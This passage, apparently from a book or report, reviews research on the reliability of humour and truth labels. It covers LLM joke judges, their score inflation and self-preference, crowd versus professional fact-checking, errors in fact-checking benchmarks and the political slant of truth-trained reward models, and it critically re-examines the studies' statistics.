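They had good reason to be careful, because people often disagree about which of two jokes is funnier. Potash and colleagues cite a study of *New Yorker* cartoon captions in which at least 80% of judges agreed on only 35% of the pairs that five or more people had compared. Five people choosing at random would reach 80% agreement on 37.5% of pairs, and ten people on 11%. So agreement was low, but how low depends on how many people judged each pair.

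### How men and women rated the same texts

Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, analysed HaHackathon, a dataset that records intended humour, funniness and offensiveness separately. It was made for a 2021 competition and contains 202,369 ratings of 10,000 texts by 1,821 annotators, all of them US citizens and native English speakers. Annotators first said whether the writer of a text intended to be humorous, regardless of whether they found it funny. If they answered yes, they rated its funniness from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". They then answered questions about whether the text was offensive.

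Most of the texts were tweets, but 2,000 came from a collection of jokes, so for those the correct answer to the first question was always yes. The table shows how men and women labelled these jokes.

| Response to a joke | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise it as a joke | 3.79% | 3.70% |
| Chose "I don't get it" | 5.77% | 7.35% |

Men and women were equally good at spotting jokes. The difference in how often they answered "I don't get it" was statistically significant but small, at about 16 answers per 1,000 ratings, and even smaller for tweets.

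The answer "I don't get it" may also measure something other than understanding. Meaney and colleagues cite earlier research in which women who heard an incomprehensible joke tended to say openly that they didn't get it, while men asked questions that hinted they didn't. A person who finds a joke unpleasant might also choose this answer to avoid rating it. The ratings don't show which of these explanations applies.

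Meaney and colleagues paired men's average funniness ratings of texts with women's. Men's averages were higher in 53.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. If the averages follow bell curves, this amounts to a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant with thousands of texts.

The choice of jokes may have made the gap larger than usual. All 2,000 jokes from the collection mention a common target of hate speech, such as women or a religious minority, and half make fun of that target. Earlier studies that Meaney and colleagues cite found that men tolerate aggressive humour more than women do, but no gender difference for nonsense humour or neutral jokes.

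### Funniness and offence

Texts that annotators found more offensive also tended to get slightly lower humour ratings. The rank correlation was −0.13 for general offence (the text attacks a group or would upset many people) and −0.19 for personal offence (the text hurt the annotator personally or on someone else's behalf). Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ranks, so a text's offensiveness is a poor predictor of its humour rating.

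Women's humour ratings fell with both general and personal offence, while men's fell with personal offence but were almost unrelated to general offence. Women also reported more personal offence. Men's average was higher in only 41.5% of pairs, a gap of roughly 0.3 standard deviations on the same assumption. This gender difference was larger than for any question about humour.

These averages don't predict how people will react to a particular joke. One joke relies on reading "blind" as a verb in a sentence about helping blind children. Women rated it 1.3 for humour and men 2.0, and women found it much more offensive. Women rated a joke about two condoms passing a gay bar 2.6 for humour and men 1.6, and men found it more offensive. Meaney and colleagues chose both jokes from the texts with the largest differences, so these jokes aren't typical, but they show that the difference between women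 and men doesn't always go in the same direction.

### The evidence on age

The paper's abstract states that older annotators were more likely to signal that they didn't understand a joke, but the paper's tests support this only weakly. The direct comparison of "I don't get it" answers across four age groups gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported test statistic of 0.0012 would give a p-value close to 1, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

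Another test compared how the age groups used the whole rating scale, and did find significant differences. Annotators aged 56 to 70 chose "I don't get it" most often, and those aged 26 to 40 chose it least often and gave the most high ratings. But the test treats every rating as independent, and each annotator rated 111 texts on average, so a few easily puzzled people could have had a large influence on the result. Meaney and colleagues don't give percentages for each age group, so we can't tell how large the differences are.

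There is better evidence that older annotators took more offence. They gave higher ratings of personal offence, and average ratings per text also differed significantly between age groups. Annotators tended to find a text less funny the more it offended them, and this link grew stronger with age.

Overall, age and gender are weak predictors of what someone will find funny, just as they were for toxicity in Sap and colleagues' study. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women would therefore remove only a small skew from humour labels.

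### Five models play Cards Against Humanity

Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players complete a sentence with one of their cards, many of which are crude. In an online version, a player sees a sentence and ten cards and picks the funniest. Every card is meant as a joke, so the player judges only how funny each one is.

Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order. The models picked the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random choice. They matched each other more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds.

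A simple rule predicted people's choices better than any of the models. It picked whichever card had won most often in other rounds, regardless of the sentence, and was right 19.1% of the time. A more complex classifier trained on players' choices reached only 19.8%. Both had the advantage of learning from 84,110 rounds by the same kind of players, while the models saw no examples. The result suggests that the models didn't know this audience's taste, but it doesn't show that they couldn't learn it.

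Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models share a sense of humour that differs from people's. High agreement between models is not enough to establish this. Suppose that in every round 20% of players prefer one card and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. A model that knows the audience perfectly will always pick the favourite, and will match a random player 20% of the time. Five such models would match each other every time. Two random players would pick the same card with probability

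0.2² + 9 × (0.8 / 9)² = 0.11

In this case, a model that matches players 18% of the time agrees with them more often than another player would. But if 60% of players prefer the same card, two players agree 38% of the time, so 18% would be a poor result.

Only one person played each round, so Fettach and colleagues couldn't calculate how often two people agree, which they list as a limitation. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the models' low score comes from the models and how much from differences between players.

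### What the models favoured

The topics of the chosen cards are better evidence of a difference in taste, because we can compare them across all rounds even with one player per round. A card can have several topics.

| Topic of the chosen card | Players | GPT-5.2 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies and bodily functions | 21% | 24% | 31–40% |
| Sex | 24% | 15% | 29–38% |
| Politics and society | 14% | 6–8% | 6–8% |
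| Identity, such as race or gender | 10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

None of the five models matched players as often as the popularity rule did, so they probably have somewhat different preferences from these players. A model that always picked the audience's favourite might also exaggerate the audience's preferences for certain topics, but it would match players at least as often as the rule. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may steer models away from jokes about politics and identity. That fits the table, but they didn't test it, for example by comparing versions of a model with and without this training.

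The models also favoured certain positions in the list of cards. DeepSeek often picked the third card, Grok the last, and Claude the early ones, while GPT and Gemini had weaker preferences. Position has nothing to do with humour, so these preferences are a bias whatever the target is. When the order changed, the models picked the same card only 50% to 63% of the time, though this was partly due to a setting that adds randomness to their answers.

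To see how far such habits explain the choices, Fettach and colleagues tried to predict each model's pick from the position and topics of the cards, without using the sentence that the card had to complete. They predicted correctly in 17% of rounds for GPT, 24% for Claude and 34% to 36% for the other three models.

Position bias doesn't explain why models agree with each other. Fettach and colleagues compared one model's choice in the first ordering with another's in the second, so two models that both tended to pick whichever card came third would usually have picked different jokes. A shared preference for certain topics could explain some of the agreement.

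The players limit the conclusions too, because they are mostly Western and chose to play a deliberately offensive game. The models matched different demographic groups about equally well, but the samples were too small to detect modest differences. The analysis also left out 282 of the 9,894 attempts, mostly because Gemini gave no usable answer, and the excluded attempts probably included some of the more offensive jokes.

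### Generous scores in a Japanese comedy game

In oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, players answer a prompt with a funny line. When the prompt was to tear up a coupon and say something, one person wrote, "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" For *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected human answers to 200 prompts and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write others. Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities, including clarity. The three models then rated the same answers.

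The table shows average funniness scores. The human answers differ in how many votes they received on the websites where people posted them. One row contains popular answers that the researchers paired with the wrong prompts.

| Answer | People's score | GPT-4.1's score | Gemini's score | Claude's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
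| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Human, from another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4.1, deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

The models gave serious answers much lower funniness scores than jokes, but were poor at distinguishing good jokes from bad ones. People scored the most popular human answers 1.33 points above the least popular, while the models' scores differed by only 0.12 to 0.25. Across all the answers, people's and models' funniness scores had a correlation of 0.17 to 0.27. Averages of four people's ratings are very noisy, so even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation below 1 with them.

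The misplaced answers suggest that part of the problem lies in judging whether a joke makes sense, before judging whether it is funny. People couldn't make sense of these answers and gave them 0.90 out of 4 for clarity, while GPT-4.1 gave them 3.16. It may have found connections that people didn't see, or it may give high scores by default. Either way, a dataset with these scores would contain many jokes labelled as funny that readers don't understand.

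Sakabe and colleagues attribute the high scores to training that makes models agreeable. They also found that people's funniness scores correlated most with how relatable an answer was, while the models' scores correlated most with how original it was. These correlations between ratings don't prove that either quality made the answers funny.

### Do models prefer their own jokes?

All three models scored model-written jokes close to or above the best human answers, while people ranked those jokes lower than average human answers. Sakabe and colleagues call this self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own or similar models' output higher than people would. But the models gave high scores to nearly everything, so we need to separate a preference for model-written jokes from a general tendency to score high.

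We can estimate how much a model favours its own jokes by comparing its scores for them with its scores for human answers that people found about equally funny. People gave GPT-4.1's jokes 1.62, which is between their scores for the least popular and average human answers. If GPT-4.1 had scored its jokes like human answers of that quality, it would have given them about 2.54, which is between its own scores for those two groups. It gave them 2.90, about 0.35 points more. The same calculation gives a difference of 0.27 for Claude and 0.06 for Gemini.

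So most of the inflation applied to jokes in general, but GPT-4.1 and Claude also gave some extra credit to model-written jokes. Neither favoured its own jokes over those of other models, and both scored Gemini's jokes highest of the three, as people did. The extra credit may therefore reflect features that model-written jokes share, such as being clear and closely related to the prompt.

Models seem to judge whether a joke is acceptable more reliably than whether it is funny. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), people and two models rated how socially sensitive jokes were and how acceptable they were between speakers and listeners of different identities. Agreement was between 0.60 and 0.85 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. But offence and funniness were only weakly related in HaHackathon, so a model that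 judges acceptability well may not judge humour well.

### Comparing jokes instead of scoring them

A judge who scores every joke too high can still choose correctly between two jokes, because the bias raises both scores equally. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) used this idea in *HumorRank* to rank joke-writing models. They had first asked Llama 3.3 70B to score jokes about news headlines on four qualities, and combined the scores into a total out of 100. The total was 70 for 88.5% of the jokes, and on 31% of the headlines every joke got the same total. They then switched to asking a model which of two jokes about the same headline was funnier.

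Having models compare jokes does not prevent self-preference. In a small trial with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each preferred their own joke in 35 of 40 comparisons (87.5%). GPT-5's jokes may just have been good, since Llama also preferred them in 84% of comparisons in the full ranking. The evidence of self-preference is stronger for Gemini, whose jokes Llama preferred only 63% of the time. Ajayi and Mitra rejected both models as judges and chose Llama, which ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine.

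They then compared Llama with three master's students, who judged 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.45 for pairs of students and between 0.43 and 0.46 for Llama and a student, so Llama agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. The study of Cards Against Humanity lacked this comparison. The result suggests that a carefully chosen model may be no worse a judge than another person.

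Unfortunately, the alphas may make all of this agreement look better than it is. Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model. Nine models took part, but only two could win any given comparison, so the formula expects too little agreement by chance. If each model won equally often, alpha would treat a disagreement rate of 8/9 as chance. Two people who tossed coins would disagree only half the time, and would get

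alpha = 1 − 0.5 / (8/9) = 0.44

The true figure for coin tosses depends on how often each model won and how often people declared a tie. But it is probably close to the alphas in the study, so the students and Llama may have agreed little more than they would by chance. If so, the equal agreement means that Llama was no worse than another student at predicting a student's choice, but we can't conclude that it had learned a taste the students shared.

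*HumorGen* (2026), another study by the same researchers, supports the same conclusion. Three people judged 60 pairs of jokes and agreed with each other on 31.7% of them. Llama matched individual votes 52.4% of the time and the consensus on 58.3% of pairs, or 35 out of 60. A coin toss would match the consensus on about 30 pairs, and 35 is within the range expected by chance, although Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as well above chance.

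Despite this, HumorGen used the same judge, Llama, rather than people to choose the jokes for its training data. Two other models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts in the style of six human-designed characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama ranked the jokes, and Ajayi and Mitra trained a small model on the ten it ranked highest for each prompt.

The trained model then ranked above several much larger ones, with Llama again as the judge. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, produced a similar ranking, so the result doesn't depend on Llama alone. Still, the model may have improved partly by learning what model judges rate highly. When Ajayi and Mitra trained it further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They say this happened because stand-up depends on live delivery. The rating would also fall if the judge scored jokes higher for being in the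 style of model-written ones. Only a larger test with human judges could show how much each explanation contributes.

### Removing the joke instead of writing one

When a model writes the jokes, it also determines what counts as a joke. In *Getting Serious about Humor*, Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by having models remove the humour from jokes that people had written. They used headlines from *The Onion* because players of an earlier online game had already edited thousands of them to sound serious. "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" becomes a plausible headline without "Delicious".

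Ten American students judged 100 headlines of each kind, with three students per headline and a majority vote.

| Headlines | Judged to be real news | Judged funny |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4's serious versions of satire | 49% | 3% |
| Players' serious versions of satire | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-4's satirical versions of serious headlines | 10% | 10% |
| *The Onion* | 4% | 24% |

GPT-4 was better than the players at making satire sound like real news, but its own satire was much weaker than *The Onion*'s. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may have narrowed this gap. In the oogiri study, people scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers only slightly lower than average human answers.

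Horvitz and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell satirical headlines from serious ones, and tested them on pairs that people had made. With the same kind of satire in training, accuracy was 80.3% when the serious headlines were the players' edits, 76.5% when they were GPT-4's edits and 66.3% when they were ordinary news. Ordinary news differs from satire in subject and style, so a classifier can learn a shortcut, as it can with *ColBERT*'s jokes and headlines. An edited headline keeps most of the original words, which leaves fewer shortcuts. When GPT-4 supplied the satire and people supplied the serious versions, accuracy was only 69.5%.

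Editing works better partly because people have already decided which jokes are funny. *The Onion* prints fewer than 3% of the headlines its writers propose, so every joke in the dataset has been through strict selection. GPT-4 only has to find the words that make a headline funny and replace them with ordinary ones. If it fails, a person can see that the result still reads like a joke, which is much easier than judging whether a new joke is good.

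The dataset also keeps the editors' bias, so a classifier trained on it learns only the kind of humour that *The Onion* publishes. The model may add a bias of its own, because if it misses some kinds of joke, it will leave them in the texts that are supposed to be serious.

The method also depends on the quality of the original labels. Horvitz and colleagues repeated the experiment with tweets that mix English and Hindi, and asked bilingual annotators to judge 125 tweets of each kind. They found only 48.0% of the tweets labelled humorous to be humorous, along with 16.8% of those labelled non-humorous. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the old and new judgements would agree on about 66% of tweets.

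Horvitz and colleagues suspect that the original and new annotators differed in background knowledge and context. The two groups may also have answered different questions. Perhaps the original annotators labelled tweets that looked like jokes, while the new ones labelled tweets that amused them. In either case, a model that edits a tweet labelled humorous will often remove a joke that the new annotators didn't see.

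Annotators still found 16.0% of the tweets humorous after GPT-4 edited them, about the same rate as for tweets labelled non-humorous. Horvitz and colleagues then had GPT-4 discard every edited tweet that it still classified as humorous. This left 56 of the 125, and people found only two of them humorous. But the filter means that GPT-4's judgement again partly determines what counts as a joke, because it also discards tweets that people would have found serious. Having people check the edited tweets instead would take more work, but would leave that judgement to them.

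## Truth: crowd fact-checkers, truth datasets and model-written facts

Unlike humour labels, truth labels can often be checked against a fact. A joke is funny to an audience if they laugh at it, but a claim can be false even if everyone in that audience believes it.

Annotators still have to make many judgments. In 2014 Tony Abbott, then prime minister of Australia, said that scrapping the carbon tax would leave every household $550 a year better off. To label this claim, an annotator must decide whose estimate of the saving to trust, whether "every household" means each one or the average one, and how far the real figure can be from $550 before the claim stops being "mostly true". Two careful people could agree on how much households would save and still choose different labels. Professional fact-checkers at ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, rated the claim between true and false.

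### How closely crowds match fact-checkers

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) tested whether untrained people reach the same verdicts as professionals. They took 180 statements by politicians that fact-checkers had already rated. Of these, 120 came from PolitiFact, an American website with six levels from "pants on fire" to "true", and 60 came from ABC, whose verdicts they reduced to three levels. They chose equal numbers from each level and from the two main parties in each country.

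About 600 crowd workers in the United States each rated nine of these statements, plus two with obvious answers as an attention check. Some used a three-level scale, some a six-level scale, and some a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers rated each statement on each scale. Workers had to support every rating with a web page found through a search tool that left out the fact-checkers' own sites. Wikipedia was their most common source, followed by YouTube, and hardly anyone looked beyond the first ten results.

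Individual workers barely agreed with each other, with alphas between 0.07 and 0.13. Their average ratings tended to rise with the experts' ratings but couldn't distinguish neighbouring PolitiFact levels such as "false" and "pants on fire". When the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into a false half and a true half, the crowd's average ratings for the two halves differed clearly on all three scales.

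Roitero and colleagues conclude that a crowd can identify true and false statements with good accuracy. But a clear difference between two averages doesn't show how many individual statements the crowd would classify correctly. For example, men are taller than women on average, but sorting people into men and women by height would misclassify many of them.

We can estimate how stable the crowd's averages are. If we treat alpha as the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from the statements, then for the average of n ratings

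reliability = n × alpha / (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

With ten workers and an alpha of 0.1, reliability is about 0.53, so we would expect the averages of two separate groups of ten workers using the same scale to correlate at about 0.53. The averages from the three scales correlated at 0.55 to 0.6 for PolitiFact statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for ABC statements. Roitero and colleagues take these low figures as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales, but noise alone could explain most of the mismatch. Raising reliability to 0.9 would take about 81 workers per statement.

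The mean of the crowd's answers matched the experts better than the median or the most common answer did. Taking the most common answer, as a majority vote does, made too many false statements look true.

### Political views and leniency

A worker's politics could affect truth labels in two ways. People with certain views might be worse at telling true from false in general, or people on all sides might be lenient towards their own party.

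Roitero and colleagues tested the first possibility. They gave each worker a discernment score, which was high if the worker rated true statements higher than other workers did and false statements lower. Liberals scored 0.45 points above conservatives on average, about a third of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.88, so the true gap could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Workers who opposed a wall on the southern US border also scored higher than those who supported it, but there was no clear difference between supporters of different parties or between workers with different views on environmental regulation. Workers who did better on a short reasoning test had slightly higher discernment scores (the correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation).

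There is also some evidence of leniency. In *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020) found that workers tended to trust statements that matched their own beliefs, even when experts had marked them as false. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* by Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) summarises this finding as greater tolerance towards statements from the worker's own party. It also attributes the finding to the 2020 study of 180 statements, but that study's tests compare how well groups of workers told true from false and don't measure how workers treated their own side.

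About 73% of the workers in La Barbera and colleagues' study used PolitiFact's website as a source, so their agreement with PolitiFact is poor evidence that a crowd can check facts independently. The larger study blocked the site for this reason.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2023), Soprano's doctoral thesis, describes a stricter test that Tim Draws and colleagues published in 2022. They first looked for patterns in earlier ratings of the same 180 statements, where Republicans seemed to overrate truth, especially for statements from their own side. They then registered seven hypotheses and tested them on 302 new workers. They converted all ratings to −1 for false, 0 for in between and 1 for true, and subtracted the experts' rating from the worker's.

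| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers overrate truth in general | Supported: 0.33 too high on average |
| Workers overrate speakers they like | Supported: rank correlation of 0.25 |
| More confident workers make larger errors | Supported: rank correlation of 0.20 |
| Workers who believe more strongly in science make smaller errors | Opposite result: slightly larger errors |
| Workers who trust politicians more make larger errors | No clear effect |
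| Workers who reason better make smaller errors | No clear effect |
| Workers are lenient towards statements from their own side | No clear effect (p = 0.11) |

The surprising result for science is fragile, because belief in science did not correlate substantially with error on its own. It predicted error only when the analysis also included trust in politicians, reasoning and confidence. The result for reasoning also does not support the small advantage that Roitero and colleagues found, though the two studies measured accuracy differently.

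Draws and colleagues recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. But their test of leniency also covered the two Australian parties, which American workers had little reason to favour. Comparing only how Democrats and Republicans rated each other's politicians would have been more sensitive. The evidence so far doesn't show whether partisan leniency is a regular problem in crowd fact-checking.

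Liking a speaker is a better predictor in these data, although it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranks. It isn't clear which causes which, because workers rated both the speaker and the statement in the same task and might have liked a politician more after finding the claim convincing.

Party averages can also be misleading. Workers rated statements by the Australian Labor Party 0.51 too high and those by the Liberal Party 0.08 too high, though presumably few of them had strong feelings about either party. Each party had only 30 statements, so the difference may reflect which ones the researchers happened to pick. Researchers who found such a gap between Democrats and Republicans in an American study might easily mistake it for partisanship.

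The most consistent error was a general tendency to rate statements as truer than they were, which Roitero and colleagues had also seen in their workers' individual ratings. Adding more workers of the same kind wouldn't remove it. Part of it may come from where workers set the threshold for "true", since the rating of a worker who considers a half-true statement closer to true than false is counted as one point too high.

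### The experts' verdicts are labels too

All these studies treat the fact-checkers as correct. Fact-checkers have more time and training than crowd workers, but they also have to interpret claims and choose evidence. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) describes how ABC does this. A researcher asks experts in the field about the evidence, the chief fact-checker reviews the statement, and the team discusses the final verdict. The published verdict doesn't show whether members of the team disagreed at first. We can't tell how much of the gap between crowds and experts comes from the crowds without knowing how often a second team of fact-checkers would reach the same verdict.

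ABC's verdicts on the 60 statements used up to 30 phrases, including "checks out" and "overstated". Reducing them to three levels makes the verdicts easier to compare but discards the reasons behind them. A statement can be misleading because its figures are wrong or because it leaves something out, and both kinds of statement may be labelled "in between". Soprano and colleagues therefore asked workers to rate correctness, completeness, precision and four other qualities separately, as well as overall truth.

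The number of truth levels can also determine whether the same answer counts as right or wrong. Roitero and colleagues group PolitiFact's "barely true" with the false ratings when they use two levels, but place it in the middle when they use three. A worker who calls such a statement false is correct on the two-level scale but too harsh on the three-level one.

The date of a judgement can matter even when definitions stay the same. Roitero and colleagues (2021) had workers judge 60 statements about COVID-19, then repeated the task three times over four months. The timing had a major effect on the quality of the ratings, for both new and returning workers. New evidence may appear between rounds, and some claims become true or false as events unfold.

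### Errors in gold labels

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined the labels of 1,749 examples from 14 datasets that developers use to test fact-checking models. Each example asks whether a document supports a statement. Four language models labelled every example, and the researchers used further model judgements to select 344 where a model had disagreed with the dataset's label and given a plausible argument. Working in pairs, the researchers then checked these by hand.

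They found that 117 gold labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. Some documents left out information, some statements had more than one reasonable reading, and others required outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

These percentages are minimums, because nobody rechecked the other 1,405 examples. If the original annotators and all four models made the same mistake, the audit would have missed it.

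At least 70 or so of the 117 wrong labels marked a supported statement as "unsupported", judging by the counts of each label before and after correction. This could be a bias of the original annotators, who may have marked a statement as unsupported when they couldn't find the relevant passage. But the auditors saw only examples selected by the models, so a tendency of the models to label statements as supported would produce the same imbalance.

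Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous cases changed the models' scores. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 out of 100, and MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine. Seo and colleagues left the four models that had helped with the audit out of this ranking. Still, the procedure only changed or removed examples where at least one of those four disagreed with the label, so it was bound to favour models that tend to agree with them. The audit is good evidence that the datasets contain errors, but weaker evidence about the correct ranking.

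Auditors don't always agree on the truth either. The next table compares three recent checks.

| Audit | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 344 examples with disputed labels | 52.4% at first |
| Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | 300 claims from model-written answers | 78% |
| Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | 50 claims from model-written answers, with the relevant passage supplied | 94% |

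We can't use these figures to rank the auditors, because the tasks were too different. Seo and colleagues deliberately chose disputed examples. The people who relabelled claims for Niwa and colleagues received the passage behind the original judgement, so they didn't have to find or choose evidence. The 94% therefore shows that people can agree on what a passage implies, but not that they would find the same passage.

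Amatya and colleagues show that the choice of evidence matters when checking facts. They studied a program that splits a model's answer into claims and searches the web for support. Where the two human auditors agreed with each other, the program was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The program gives false claims the same label as true claims for which the search returns no results. When the researchers replaced the web search with the Wikipedia article on the biography's subject, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for methods that gave long answers. In a separate test of short answers, using a different model as the judge changed up to a third of the labels on one dataset.

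Niwa and colleagues tried to remove some of this uncertainty by giving each claim in their dataset a reference date and limiting annotators to an approved list of sources, such as government sites and established newspapers. The 1,913 claims come from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators could also answer that there was not enough information, which became the final label for 29% of the claims. The correct answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so without a date many labels would gradually become wrong.

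An approved list of sources can also be biased, because a claim that contradicts the government is harder to support from official sources. But the list is public, so other researchers can examine and change it. When annotators each search the web in their own way, their choice of sources is much harder to examine.

### Training models to prefer true statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on fact-checking datasets could give it a political slant. They began with three existing reward models trained on people's preferences, all of which gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones. People may prefer an answer for many reasons besides truth, so they then trained new reward models on truth alone.

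They used three existing datasets and had GPT-4 and Google's Gemini write a fourth. The next table gives examples from the paper, some slightly reworded.

| Dataset | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, based on Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt is incapable of taking part in sports |
| SciQ, science questions | If you plot position against time, the slope is the velocity | If you plot position against time, the slope is the trajectory |
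| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Americans are taller on average than people in Haiti | Americans are taller on average than people in Finland |
| Model-written facts | Orangutans are great apes | Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun |

For the last dataset, the researchers asked for obvious facts and falsehoods without opinions or politics. They grouped similar statements and kept one true and one false statement from each of 2,000 groups. When they checked several hundred by hand, 90% to 95% were objectively true or false. One of the falsehoods printed in the paper is that the world's population is about 6 billion, which was correct around 2000.

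A reward model learns from pairs. In the standard method, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(score of true statement − score of false statement)))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the true statement scores 2 points higher. Training therefore pushes the scores of true and false statements apart, but it doesn't specify how to score a statement about paid family leave. That score depends on what the model generalises from the facts and from its earlier training.

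Fulay and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, on each dataset. They repeated this five times with different splits of the data. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

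The 12 results aren't independent, because all 12 models belong to one family and scored the same political statements. A single quirk of the family or the statements could affect every result. If the results were independent coin tosses, at least 11 would favour the left only about 0.3% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply here. The count shows that the slant is consistent in this setup, but it is much weaker evidence that the slant would appear in another.

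### The search for politics and give-away words

Explicit politics in the training data probably doesn't explain the results, because the researchers removed the political examples they had found before training the 12 models. To find them, they had GPT-4 suggest political keywords, searched the datasets and read the matches. About 2% of the examples in TruthfulQA and less than 1% in the other datasets were political. SciQ, for instance, contained 35 examples about climate change, including one on human actions as the cause of recent global warming. GPT-3.5 also found very little political content when it checked 1,000 examples per dataset.

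A less obvious explanation is an annotation artefact. If false statements often contain "not", and right-leaning statements do too, a model could score right-leaning statements lower without learning anything about their truth. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a classifier that counts phrases of one to three words. It rates a statement as more likely to be true if its phrases are more common among the true examples. This classifier can't understand a political position, so a slant in its scores would suggest that the wording is responsible.

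The classifier showed a similar political slant to the reward models with the model-written facts, but its results had no clear relationship to theirs with the other three datasets. Artefacts are therefore the most likely explanation for the slant from the model-written facts, but the test gives little support for that explanation in the other datasets. Asking a model for plain, uncontroversial facts can evidently produce data whose wording favours one side of politics.

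The test may still have missed artefacts in the human-made datasets, because counting phrases detects only exact wording. The paper prints ten false statements from FEVER, and seven contain a negative or restrictive expression such as "refused", "incapable" or "only ever". None of the matching true statements do. A neural network might learn that negative statements tend to be false and apply this to words that never occur in FEVER's falsehoods, which the phrase counter couldn't do.

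That would matter because the political statements also differ in tone. In the nine pairs that Fulay and colleagues print, the left-leaning statements all support a policy, a reform or a right, while most of the right-leaning ones oppose something. One right-leaning statement is that subsidies for clean energy "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". The explanation is speculative and rests on a few examples, but researchers could test it by matching true and false statements for tone before training.

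### Other explanations for the slant

The slant may instead come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Pythia's training text could associate left-leaning positions with careful or factual writing, and training on truth might then carry that association into the scores. The stronger slant in larger models fits this, since they probably learn more such associations. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and others in which models leaned further right after pretraining and moved left with later training. That makes pretraining alone a less likely source of a left-leaning slant, although Santurkar's work used other models and asked them for opinions.

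Some facts may also have a real connection to some political positions. A model that learns from a SciQ example that the ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation might score statements in favour of environmental protection higher. The fact isn't partisan, so a search for political keywords could easily miss such examples.

If facts about science caused the slant, it should be strongest on scientific topics. The next table shows how much the slant varied by topic. The gap for each topic is the overall effect plus the topic's own effect from the paper's regression. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The columns use different scoring scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

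| Topic | Models trained on truth | Models trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

In the models trained on truth, the gap was over three times as large for labour unions as for climate change, and right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty. Neither unions nor the death penalty has much to do with science, so a link with scientific facts doesn't explain the overall pattern well, although removing the climate examples may have weakened the effect on that topic. In the models trained on preferences, climate change had the largest gap, which suggests that the two kinds of training produce their slants in partly different ways.

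Training the same models again with the true and false labels swapped would help explain the slant. If the slant reversed, it would have to depend on a difference between the true and false statements, whether in truth or wording. If the models still favoured the left, the cause would more likely be pretraining or the political statements themselves.

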